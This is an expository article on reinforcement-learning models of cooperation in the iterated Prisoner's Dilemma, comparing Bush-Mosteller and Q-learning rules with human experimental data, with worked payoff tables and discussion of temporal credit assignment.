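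Players in these models are almost equally likely to choose either strategy, so neighbours' choices are nearly independent and clusters do not form. Amaral, Wardil and Perc (2016), in *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*, found that the network also had little effect when each player aspired to the average payoff of its neighbours. Cooperators and defectors formed small checkerboard patterns instead of large clusters. The details matter somewhat more when players react more strongly. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, a 2023 analysis of self-evaluating players, found that a population can then have several steady levels of cooperation or enter a state it cannot leave. Ezaki and Masuda's learners can benefit from a fixed network because their probabilities of cooperating carry over from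 one round to the next, so neighbours have time to form the same habit.

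## How well the rule describes people

Modellers usually choose a learner's aspiration level and how strongly it responds to payoffs. Researchers can instead estimate both from people's choices in experiments. The Bush-Mosteller rule describes how people in groups change their behaviour from round to round about as well as rival rules do. However, the aspiration levels that fit these people are mostly too low to produce reliable cooperation between learners. The rule also misses much of what people do when they keep meeting the same partner.

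### Conditional and moody cooperation

People in repeated group dilemmas often cooperate more in a round if more of the others cooperated in the previous one, a pattern called conditional cooperation. In several Prisoner's Dilemma experiments on networks, the pattern held mainly for players who had just cooperated themselves. Players who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate after seeing many neighbours cooperate, and sometimes less likely. Researchers call this dependence on the player's own last move moody conditional cooperation.

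*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) shows that both patterns can arise in simulated players who see only their own payoffs, without watching their neighbours and following a conditional rule. The simulations placed 100 Bush-Mosteller learners on a 10 by 10 grid for 25 rounds. Each learner made one move per round against all four neighbours and received the average payoff, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The learners used the tanh formula with a fixed aspiration level, started with a cooperation probability of 0.5 and did the opposite of what they intended 20% of the time.

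The learners get information about their neighbours through their own payoffs. A cooperator earns 3f and a defector earns 1 + 4f, where f is the fraction of the learner's neighbours who cooperate. The table shows how one round changes the intended probability of cooperating from a starting value of 0.5, with an aspiration level of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.4.

| Neighbours who cooperated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
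|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| After defecting | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Both cooperating and defecting are more rewarding when more neighbours cooperate. The learner therefore becomes a conditional cooperator after cooperating but not after defecting. In the full simulation, cooperation after a defection stayed level or fell only slightly as more neighbours cooperated. One reason it did not fall further is that players who have just defected tend to have a low probability of cooperating already.

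Both patterns appeared when the aspiration level was between 0 (the payoff for being exploited) and 1 (the payoff for mutual defection) and the sensitivity was not too small. They disappeared at an aspiration level of 2. At that level, a learner surrounded by defectors would lower its probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.17 after cooperating but raise it to 0.69 after defecting, whereas people in the experiments were more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated.

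Learners reliably reach mutual cooperation when their aspiration level is between 1 and 3, but the learners that resemble people have a lower one and can also settle into mutual defection. This fits poorly with the account of cooperation as stochastic collusion. Ezaki and colleagues compare the learners that resemble people to noisy grim-trigger players and suggest that people may have evolved to behave this way to protect themselves from exploitation. In public goods experiments, where players choose how much to contribute to a shared pool, between 2.5% and 33% of participants never contribute. Such a person could exploit a win-stay, lose-shift player every other round.

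The patterns also appeared on a random network, in groups of five without a network, and when up to half the players always defected. The network's small role agrees with the laboratory study *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, in which placing people on a grid did not raise cooperation and players did not imitate their most successful neighbours.

### Fitting the rule to individual choices

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tried to predict what each person would do, which is harder than reproducing an average pattern. They had 200 students at Hokkaido University play in groups of four. In each round of their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player received 25 yen and could give up 15 yen so that each of the other three gained 10. The students also played a public goods game, and each game lasted 20 rounds. Half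 of the students kept the same partners throughout, and the other half changed partners every round. All could see their current partners' previous moves and payoffs.

Cooperation declined over the rounds and was higher in fixed groups. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players in fixed groups cooperated more after their partners had cooperated, whether or not they had cooperated themselves. Their own last move affected only their overall level of cooperation. This differs from the moody pattern in the earlier experiments. Players did not cooperate conditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma when partners changed every round.

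Horita and colleagues fitted four models to 1,900 decisions in each treatment. The next table gives the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. The percentages, calculated from the reported likelihoods, are the typical probability that a model assigned to the move a player made. Guessing at random would give 50%.

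| Model | AIC, fixed groups | Probability | AIC, changing groups | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 53% | 2,279 | 55% |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 59% | 1,869 | 61% |
| Bush-Mosteller | 1,901 | 61% | 1,522 | 67% |
| Roth-Erev | 1,899 | 61% | 1,611 | 66% |

The two learning models fitted best, although their advantage over the moody model in fixed groups was only about two percentage points per decision. In the public goods game, the moody model fitted fixed groups best, and the learning models fitted changing groups best.

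The fitted aspiration level was below 10 yen, the lowest payoff in the game. According to the fitted model, every outcome satisfied the players, so any move became more likely after they made it. This is the version of the rule that Cross studied, in which a payoff can reinforce an action but never discourage it. In Macy's account, learners move toward cooperation because mutual defection disappoints them, which cannot happen in the fitted model.

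The good fit may also partly reflect stable differences between people. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, between 25% and 45% of players almost always made the same move. A learner that is satisfied by every payoff can imitate such a person, because each defection makes the next more likely. The conditional models imitate such people less well because they use only the previous round.

Estimates of people's aspiration levels differ. *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* fits a model in which people choose by recalling similar past situations. The estimated aspiration level lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, the range in which Bush-Mosteller learners reliably cooperate. But the aspiration level has a different role in that model, so the estimate does not directly apply to Bush-Mosteller learners.

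Other evidence suggests that payoffs do drive learning, even when people can see what their partners do. In Bereby-Meyer and Roth, *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, some players received payoffs that varied randomly but had the same average as the ordinary payoffs. These players could still observe every past move, but the noise greatly reduced their ability to learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When players met a new opponent each time, noise slowed the decline of cooperation. Both effects make sense if random payoffs slow learning, whether players are learning to cooperate or to defect.

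### Cooperating without knowing it

The strongest evidence for a rule that ignores other players comes from experiments whose participants do not know there are other players. In the 1950s, Joseph Sidowski seated pairs of people in separate rooms, each with two buttons. One button gave the other person a point, and the second gave that person an electric shock. Neither person was told this or knew that the other existed. Later experimenters used only points. Colman, Pulford and colleagues report in *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations* that about 75% of choices were typically cooperative after 200 rounds, and that a few pairs came to cooperate in every round.

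This minimal social situation is a clean test of learning from payoffs, though it is not quite a social dilemma, because a player's choice doesn't affect its own payoff and so neither player has a reason to defect. Two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift would cooperate by the third round at the latest, because here too a mismatch leads to one round of mutual defection and then to lasting cooperation.

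People learn much more slowly, as Bush-Mosteller learners do. If a reward gives a stimulus of 1 and a punishment gives −1, and two learners have the same probability p of cooperating, the expected change in p is l(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where l is the learning rate. The self-correcting equilibrium is therefore at one half, and a pair leaves it for full cooperation only after a lucky run. An average cooperation rate of 75%, with a few pairs cooperating in every round, is roughly what we would expect if some pairs had reached full cooperation and others had stayed near one half.

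Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 85 students, networked computers and real money. In each of 200 rounds, a player earned either five pence or nothing, depending on another player's choice. None of the students guessed that other people were involved. Cooperation rose slowly in the ten pairs, though the trend was clear only in a time-series analysis. It did not rise in groups of three, four or six, where each player's choice determined the payoff of the next player in a circle. Strict win-stay, lose-shift predicts that groups of four will learn to cooperate too. But in a larger group, the effect of a choice passes through other people before it returns to the person who made it, and a single unexpected move can disrupt this process.

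The students learned more from rewards than from earning nothing. After a reward, they repeated their choice about twice as often as they changed it, but after earning nothing, they showed no clear tendency to switch. The standard Bush-Mosteller rule uses the same learning rate for satisfying and disappointing payoffs, so it would need two rates to reproduce this difference. The finding fits the Japanese data, which the rule described best when no payoff counted as a disappointment.

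### Learning moves or learning strategies

The behavior of pairs who know they are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to explain. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, return to a game from Rapoport and Chammah's experiments in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection −1, exploiting a cooperator 10 and being exploited −10. Over 300 rounds, cooperation rose from about 30% in the second block of 50 rounds to more than half in the last block. Simple learning models that leave out reciprocity predict that cooperation will decline, as Erev and Roth had argued in 2001.

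The Bush-Mosteller rule can predict cooperation, but only with particular settings. With an aspiration level of 0, the older stimulus formula gives mutual cooperation a stimulus of only 0.1, because it divides by the largest gap between a payoff and the aspiration level, which is 10. The self-correcting equilibrium is then at a cooperation probability of about 0.19. At a learning rate of 0.5, a pair would need to make the same choice as each other 41 rounds in a row to get from there past 0.9, so 300 rounds would almost never be enough. The tanh formula with a sensitivity of 3 makes the players nearly pure win-stay, lose-shift players, who cooperate within a few rounds. People fell between these extremes. A moderate sensitivity might reproduce their slow rise in cooperation, but a modeller would have to look at the data to choose it.

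Erev and Roth describe a test by Danieli of whether keeping the same partner affects cooperation. People in fixed pairs cooperated in 65% of the last 50 rounds, compared with 15% for people who played the same game in groups of four with new pairings every round. Erev and Roth attribute the difference to reciprocity and to players teaching each other, which matter less when partners change. The difference doesn't rule out simpler learning, since Bush-Mosteller learners also build shared habits more easily with a fixed partner.

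In 2001, Erev and Roth changed what players learn about. According to Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues (2002), in *Learning Strategies*, they let players choose among cooperating, defecting and playing tit-for-tat, which made the model's predictions significantly better. Hanaki and colleagues thought it arbitrary to include tit-for-tat and no other strategy, so they gave simulated players all 26 strategies that need at most two internal states, including grim trigger and a strategy that punishes a defection once.

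In their model, a player keeps a strategy for a number of rounds and then judges it by its average payoff over those rounds. In 20 rounds of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 4 once and 1 nineteen times, an average of 1.15, while always cooperating averages 3. The average for always defecting therefore includes the effect of retaliation. A learner that judges single moves credits the first defection with the 4 and does not count the later retaliation against it.

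Hanaki and colleagues first let 1,000 simulated players learn against changing partners, then paired them for 50 rounds to match an experiment with 48 people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 9, 8, 2 and 1, more than half of the human pairs earned close to 8 each per round, and most simulated pairs also cooperated. The evidence against learning over moves is stronger in Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Most human pairs took turns, and so did the simulated pairs that learned strategies. A Bush-Mosteller learner cannot take turns reliably, because it keeps no record of whose turn it is.

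The comparison is less decisive for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hanaki and colleagues chose the settings that worked best across their four games and found that some learners that choose among single moves also reached mutual cooperation.

### The chance of another round

In many experiments, people play a series of repeated games, each with a new partner, and a random draw after every round decides whether the game continues. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gathered data from such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium, which requires a high enough continuation probability, δ. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, expanded the collection to 161 sessions with 2,612 participants.

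| Continuation probability | Value in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game | Sessions | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium | below 1/3 | 20 | 10.5% |
| High enough for equilibrium, but cooperation is risky | 1/3 to 1/2 | 28 | 18.6% |
| High enough for cooperation to be the safer choice | above 1/2 | 113 | 53.6% |

The upper threshold is the value of δ at which grim trigger and always defecting do equally well for a player when half of the other players use each. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, this happens at δ = 1/2, where both strategies earn a total of 3.5 on average. The sharp rise in cooperation above this point suggests that people need cooperation to be not only sustainable but also rewarding enough to make up for the risk of meeting a defector.

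The Bush-Mosteller rule has no term for δ, the chance of another round, so two learners with the same payoffs so far behave identically whether δ is 10% or 90%. A higher δ can affect them only indirectly, by giving a pair more rounds in which to form a habit.

People do not seem to work out in advance how δ should affect their play. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder cite evidence that δ has no apparent effect on the first repeated game of a session but a substantial effect on later ones. People also cooperate more after a game that lasted longer than expected, although its length does not predict the length of the next one. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette, reports that cooperation falls to low levels with experience when it cannot be an equilibrium. These patterns look like learning from the outcomes of whole games rather than single rounds.

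People also respond to a known final round. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players of finitely repeated games learn to cooperate conditionally until a certain round and then defect, and that the first defection comes earlier as they gain experience. A Bush-Mosteller learner does not track the round number, so it cannot learn to defect at the end of one game and cooperate at the start of the next.

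### Predicting new experiments

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built these findings into a model with six parameters. Players learn only whether to cooperate or defect on the first move of each repeated game. When a game ends, the model credits the total payoff to that first move. Later moves depend only on what both players did in the previous round, with probabilities that stay the same for everyone.

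The data give some support to this division. People cooperated in 97% of cases after mutual cooperation, 31% after being exploited, 33% after exploiting a partner and 5% after mutual defection. Like people, a Bush-Mosteller learner with an aspiration level of 2 in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game behaves the same after exploiting as after being exploited. But after mutual defection the learner becomes more cooperative, while people almost always defect again. Some of them were probably already committed defectors, so the 5% overstates how strongly one round of mutual defection discourages cooperation.

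The model scales payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. If exploiting a cooperator is worth 3, being exploited is worth −2 and δ is 0.8, a player has a 43% chance of cooperating in the first round of the first game. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, the chance of cooperating at the start of the next game rises to 66%. If the player instead exploits its partner once and both then defect for four rounds, the chance falls to 31%. Cooperation earns more credit in longer games, so δ affects behaviour even though players don't use it in any calculation. Since mutual defection is worth 0, it neither encourages nor discourages any action, much as if the players' aspiration level were the payoff for mutual defection.

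Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the model by predicting average cooperation in sessions that they had not used to estimate it.

| Prediction method | Mean squared error | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same average for every session | 0.0517 | 23 |
| Belief learning over strategies | 0.0191 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning over strategies | 0.0175 | 13 |
| Best machine learning method | 0.0143 | 12 |
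| Learning about the first move only | 0.0138 | 12 |

The model also outperformed the machine learning methods at predicting sessions with payoffs and continuation probabilities of a kind it had not been trained on. Letting players learn about their moves after every outcome, not only at the start, did not improve the model. The models in which players learn whole strategies such as tit-for-tat did significantly worse, which weakens the case for Erev and Roth's remedy. People may mostly learn whether opening with cooperation is worthwhile, and learn little about how to respond to a partner during a session.

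The main comparison did not include the Bush-Mosteller rule with single-round payoffs. But the model's success supports one of the rule's central ideas, that people repeat what has paid off. It also supports the idea that chance matters. When δ was not far above the upper threshold, cooperation rates in simulated sessions with the same rules and the same kind of players still varied widely after 10,000 repeated games, with a 90% interval from 0% to 79%.

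## What temporal credit assignment is, and what the rule does without it

The model that best predicted cooperation in new experiments credits the payoff from a whole game to its opening move. The Bush-Mosteller rule credits each payoff to the move the learner just made, which causes errors when the payoff depends on an earlier move. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, a slow Bush-Mosteller learner cooperates in just over a third of rounds and earns about 1.73 per round, while steady cooperation would earn 3. A learner that estimates what will follow from each move can find the better policy.

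### Credit for delayed payoffs

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later payoff. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates it with chess, where a player gets a reward only at the end of the game. A win results from the whole sequence of moves, not only the final one.

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the credit assignment problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky asked whether each of a million decisions could receive a millionth of the credit, and thought this worked only if the decisions were largely independent. He also described linear learning rules of the Bush-Mosteller kind, but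 doubted that such gradual learning should be central to intelligent machines.

Pignatelli and colleagues define temporal credit assignment as learning an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. They distinguish it from structural credit assignment, which is about which parts of a neural network deserve the credit, and multi-agent credit assignment, which is about which agent does.

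The computer scientist Richard Sutton studied the problem in his dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), he proposed learning from the difference between successive predictions instead of waiting to compare a prediction with the final outcome. Suppose a chess player estimates a 70% chance of winning before a move and a 40% chance after the opponent's reply. The drop is a reason to blame the move before the game ends.

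*Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) compared several ways of assigning credit with the behaviour of people who searched an 11 by 11 grid for the most valuable of four targets. Each person had 40 attempts at the same grid, and each step carried a small penalty. A model that gave every step on a route equal credit for the target matched people's performance best. Models that learned from the differences between successive predictions, including Q-learning, did worse than people at first and better in the end. Q-learning is therefore a useful benchmark for what a learner could achieve, but it may not describe people well. The task involved no other player, so it shows little about how people assign credit in social dilemmas.

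### The Q-learning update

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The learner keeps an estimate, Q, for each move in each state, where a state might be both players' last moves. Q(state, move) estimates the total payoff from making that move in that state and choosing the best moves afterward. After each round, the learner revises the estimate for the move it has just made:

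new Q(state, move) = (1 − α)·Q(state, move) + α·[payoff + γ·max Q(next state)]

- Q(state, move) on the right is the old estimate.
- The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the learner gives to the new information in the square bracket.
- The payoff is what the learner has just received.
- The term max Q(next state) is the highest estimate among the moves available in the state that follows.
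- The discount factor γ is the weight of the next state's estimate. Because that estimate already discounts later rounds, a payoff k rounds ahead has a weight of γ to the power k.

The temporal-difference error is the term in square brackets minus the old estimate. It is positive when a move turns out better than the learner expected, counting both the payoff and the estimated value of the next state. A move with a high immediate payoff can therefore receive a low estimate if it leads to a bad state.

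Zheng and colleagues describe a common way to choose moves from the estimates. With a small probability ε the learner picks a move at random, and otherwise it makes the move with the highest estimate in its current state.

### A value learner against tit-for-tat

Garrido-Merchán shows that playing against tit-for-tat is a decision problem with two states. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's last move, so that move determines whether the partner will cooperate or defect next. The learner needs to know nothing else about its partner, so it can treat the game as a single-agent problem.

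Take payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9, and a game that is certain to continue. A player who always cooperates earns a total of

3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

A player who defects once and then always cooperates earns 4 in the first round and 0 in the second, when tit-for-tat retaliates. From the third round, it earns 3 every time. Its total is

4 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 28.3.

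The same calculation gives the correct estimate for every move in both states, assuming that the learner chooses the best moves afterward.

| State | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | 30 | 28.3 |
| Tit-for-tat is about to defect | 27 | 25.3 |

With these payoffs, defecting gains one point in the current round, whatever the partner does, and loses three points in the next round, because the partner then defects instead of cooperating. The next round is weighted by γ = 0.9, so cooperating is better by 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 in both states. In general, the advantage is 3γ − 1, so an ideal value learner cooperates when γ is above 1/3, the threshold found earlier, and defects when γ is below it.

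The change is less simple in Garrido-Merchán's version with T = 5, where defecting gains two points against a cooperator but only one against a defector. At γ = 0.6, the best policy is to defect when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperate when it is about to defect. This alternation has a discounted return of 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. It is best for any γ between 1/4 and 2/3, so a learner can value the future and still exploit tit-for-tat every other round.

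A Q-learner has to learn these values by playing instead of calculating them. The next table follows a learner with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. All its estimates start at 30, and it always makes the move with the highest estimate. It breaks ties by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Learner | Payoff | Estimate for the learner's move in that state |
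|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 4 | 30 → 30.50 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 0 | 30 → 28.73 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 4 | 30.50 → 30.75 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 1 | 30 → 29.00 |
| 5 | defects | defects | 1 | 29.00 → 28.05 |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | 0 | 28.73 → 28.20 |
| 7 | cooperates | defects | 4 | 30.75 → 30.07 |
| 8 | defects | cooperates | 0 | 28.20 → 27.63 |
| 9 | cooperates | defects | 4 | 30.07 → 29.66 |
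| 10 | defects | defects | 1 | 28.05 → 27.15 |
| 11 | defects | cooperates | 0 | 27.63 → 27.31 |
| 12 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 30 → 30 |

At first, the estimate for defecting against a cooperator rises each time the learner tries it. Meanwhile, the punishments lower both estimates for the state in which tit-for-tat is about to defect. In round 7, the learner again earns 4, but the best estimate in the state that follows has dropped to 28.20. The term in square brackets is therefore 4 + 0.9 × 28.20 = 29.38, and the estimate for defecting falls. The punishments thus lower the estimate for the move that caused them by first lowering the estimates for the state that follows it. After round 9, the estimate for defecting is below 30, and the learner cooperates from round 12 onward.

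The starting estimates matter in such a short run. If they had all been 0 and the learner had happened to cooperate first, it would have kept cooperating without trying defection. Watkins's thesis included a sketch of a proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values, but this holds only if the learner keeps trying every move in every state.

### State, foresight and a partner who learns

Q-learning gives the learner a state and a discount factor, which do different jobs. Against tit-for-tat, neither helps without the other. The next table shows the estimated value of cooperating minus that of defecting for four learners, once their estimates have settled.

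| Learner | Estimated advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|
| State, γ = 0.9 | +1.7 |
| State, γ = 0 | −1 |
| No state, γ = 0.9 | −1 |
| No state, γ = 0 | −1 |

A learner with γ = 0 ignores how its current move affects later payoffs, even if its state shows what tit-for-tat will do next. When tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, the learner gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. When tit-for-tat is about to defect, it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting pays more in both states, so it always defects.

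A learner with γ = 0.9 and no state gives weight to the next round, but it has only one estimate of that round's value. It adds 0.9 times its best estimate to the payoff from either move, so the addition cannot favour cooperation. If the learner keeps mixing its moves and cooperates with a slowly changing probability p, tit-for-tat also cooperates in about a fraction p of rounds. Defecting then earns one point more on average, as in a single round, whatever the discount factor. A learner that always follows its highest estimate instead makes the same move for many rounds at a time. Tit-for-tat matches it in most of those rounds, so cooperation can earn more than defection for a while.

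Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported level of cooperation reflects the learner's memory and discount factor at least as much as its learning rule. An experimenter who compares a learner with memory to one without is comparing what they can represent as well as how they learn.

The state a learner needs depends on its partner's strategy. Against tit-for-tat, the learner's own last move is enough. Against grim trigger, which defects forever after the learner's first defection, the state must record whether the learner has ever defected. Zheng and colleagues note that a state with too little information prevents good decisions, while one with too much may exceed a realistic player's memory and capacity to learn.

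Neither a state nor a discount factor accounts for a partner who is also learning. The values 30 and 28.3 are correct only while the partner keeps playing tit-for-tat. According to Garrido-Merchán, a learner can treat a partner as part of its surroundings if the partner's behaviour is fixed, but not if the partner is learning at the same time. The same move in the same state may then lead to different results later, so past experience becomes a poor guide.

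Learning can even invite defection. Tanabe and Masuda point out that a learner must try different moves, and that its partner may see these trials as random behaviour, against which it is rational to defect.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example where a partner's learning leads to a poor outcome even though both players always receive the same payoff. Each chooses among three actions. The pair earns 10 if both choose action 0, 6 if both choose action 1 and 4 if both choose action 2. It loses 20 if one chooses 0 and the other 1, and every other combination earns nothing. While a partner is still choosing at random, the average payoffs from the three actions are −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Independent Q-learners attribute the losses caused by their partner's exploration to their own choices, so they settle on action 2 and earn 4 instead of 10.

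### Q-learning without a state or a future

If the learner has no state and γ is 0, the Q-learning update becomes

new Q(move) = (1 − α)·Q(move) + α·payoff

This is the habituation formula with α in place of the habituation rate h. In effect, the learner has a separate aspiration level for each move, which follows the payoffs that move has earned. Like a Bush-Mosteller learner, it responds to the difference between its latest payoff and a standard, and it credits the whole difference to the move it just made. Despite these similarities, the two learners can behave very differently.

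A Bush-Mosteller learner compares every payoff with the same aspiration level and changes the probability of a move directly. The Q-learner stores estimates and needs a separate rule for choosing between moves, so it compares the two moves with each other.

The difference is clearest against a partner who always defects. Suppose a Q-learner with α = 0.5 starts with both estimates at 2 and defects. It earns 1, so its estimate for defecting falls to 1.5. It then cooperates, earns 0, and lowers its estimate for cooperating to 1. From then on it defects, the better of two poor moves, because repeated payoffs of 1 bring the estimate for defecting closer to 1 but never below it.

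Against an unconditional defector, a slow Bush-Mosteller learner with a fixed aspiration level of 2 earns less than that level from either move, so it never settles on one. Its probability of cooperating, p, falls by p·l after it cooperates and rises by (1 − p)·l/2 after it defects. The average change is zero when p² = (1 − p)²/2, or p ≈ 0.41. The learner therefore keeps cooperating in about 41% of rounds and earns about 0.59 per round, when it could earn 1 by always defecting.

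The learners also explore differently. A Bush-Mosteller learner that has settled into cooperation almost stops trying defection, while a Q-learner that chooses at random with a fixed probability ε keeps trying all its actions.

Another common choice rule, softmax, makes each move's probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), so a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. Garrido-Merchán explains that, as learning steps become very small, softmax Q-learners follow the replicator equation, as Cross's learners do, but with an added term that pushes the probabilities toward equality, as mutation does in a population. This result is exact for a variant of Q-learning that updates the estimates for all moves at once, and approximate for ordinary Q-learning.

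In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, where defecting always earns one point more in the current round, the added term keeps the probability of cooperating at 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), which is 27% at τ = 1 and 12% at τ = 0.5. This cooperation comes from partly random choices. A Bush-Mosteller learner cooperates in about 37% of rounds because the payoff from mutual defection is below its aspiration level.

### The Bush-Mosteller learner against tit-for-tat

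A slow Bush-Mosteller learner's probability of cooperating, p, hardly changes from one round to the next. Since tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, it also cooperates with a probability of about p. The learner therefore gets almost the same mixture of outcomes as it would against a copy of itself. With an aspiration level of 2, the average change in p is again zero near p = 0.37, the self-correcting equilibrium for two such learners, and the learner again earns about 1 + 2p = 1.73 per round.

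At that level, cooperating earns 1.10 on average and defecting earns 2.10. Defection looks better because its extra point comes immediately. The learner loses three points as a result one round later, whichever move it makes then.

If the learner defects and then cooperates, the rule weakens cooperation in response to the retaliation, as it did for the learner with a moving aspiration level. If the learner defects twice instead, it earns 1 in the second round and the rule weakens defection, which happens to be the move that provoked the retaliation. This is one reason cooperation doesn't disappear.

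In Thorndike's account of learning, a late punishment has little effect, whereas the Bush-Mosteller rule applies it in full to the learner's most recent move, even if an earlier move caused it.

This particular problem would be solved if the learner used each payoff to strengthen or weaken its move from the round before. Tit-for-tat always cooperates after the learner has cooperated, so the next payoff is 3 or 4, both above the aspiration level of 2. It always defects after the learner has defected, so the next payoff is 1 or 0. Every payoff would then raise the learner's probability of cooperating. But this works only because tit-for-tat responds after exactly one round, and a modeller would have to build that delay into the rule. Q-learning does not need the delay to be specified in advance if its state includes the relevant history.

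Discounting has a related weakness. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) criticises it for giving more credit to actions closer to a payoff, whether or not they contributed more to it. This does little harm against tit-for-tat, which punishes defection in the next round, but it matters more when a move's consequences take longer to appear.

A Bush-Mosteller learner can also reach mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat by chance, without connecting defection with its punishment. If the learner starts cooperating, tit-for-tat does too, and each payoff of 3 makes the learner more likely to cooperate again. Once tit-for-tat is cooperating, a learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a cooperation probability of 0.9 has a 66% chance of cooperating in every later round. For two such learners playing each other, the chance that both do so is 44%, because either might defect first, while tit-for-tat never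 does. At a learning rate of 1/16, the chance against tit-for-tat is about 4%.

As with two learners, lasting cooperation is eventually certain if nobody makes mistakes, but slow learners may take far too long to reach it. At a learning rate of 0.5, a rough calculation suggests the learner needs a few hundred rounds on average.

Once a fast learner has settled into cooperation, it earns 3 per round, as a successful Q-learner does. The two differ after a mistake. Suppose each defects once by accident and earns 4. The Q-learner is then in the state where tit-for-tat is about to defect, and its estimates there are 27 for cooperating and 25.3 for defecting. It therefore cooperates, earns 0, and goes back to earning 3 from the next round, so it loses two points in total from the accident.

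The Bush-Mosteller learner's probability of cooperating falls from almost 1 to 0.5. If it cooperates in the next round, it earns 0 and the probability falls to 0.25, so making the correct move leaves it less likely to cooperate again. It has only about a 2% chance of returning to lasting cooperation without defecting on tit-for-tat again. Otherwise, it goes back to drifting between cooperation and defection until another lucky run.

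## Whether learners that value the future cooperate

Two learners that both value the future can learn to cooperate, but they can also learn to defect and keep defecting. A Q-learner with the right state and a discount factor γ above 1/3 eventually cooperates with tit-for-tat, whose strategy is fixed. When the partner is also learning, mutual defection is stable however much both players value later payoffs. Whether they stop defecting depends on the payoffs, what they remember, how fast they learn and how often they explore.

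### Early experiments with two learners

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) tested Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more trouble against each other because each learner's behaviour changed as the other was learning. The most successful learners used a longer history of play, kept their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

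Masuda and Ohtsuki (2009) studied this question mathematically in *A Theoretical Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Learners with two states learned to cooperate with partners who retaliate, and to defect against partners who always cooperate or always defect. Learners with four states did well against a wider range of partners. In simulations, two four-state learners could establish mutual cooperation if their learning rates were small enough.

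### Strategies that two learners can sustain

Two Q-learners that explore enough can settle only where each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, because each eventually finds any move that beats the one it usually makes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out where this happens for learners whose state is both players' last moves. In their game, a player who cooperates loses c points and the partner gains b. The 4, 3, 1, 0 game is the same game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for each player in every round.

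| Strategy that both players use | Stable if | In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | always | at every γ |
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ > 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | never | never |

The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift comes from comparing two plans. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that both players have been cooperating. Continuing to cooperate is worth 30. A player who defects earns 4, then 1 in a round of mutual defection, and then 3 in every later round:

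4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2.

Cooperating is better by 0.8 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. In general, its advantage is 2γ − 1, which is positive only if γ is above 1/2. Grim trigger has a lower threshold because its punishment never ends.

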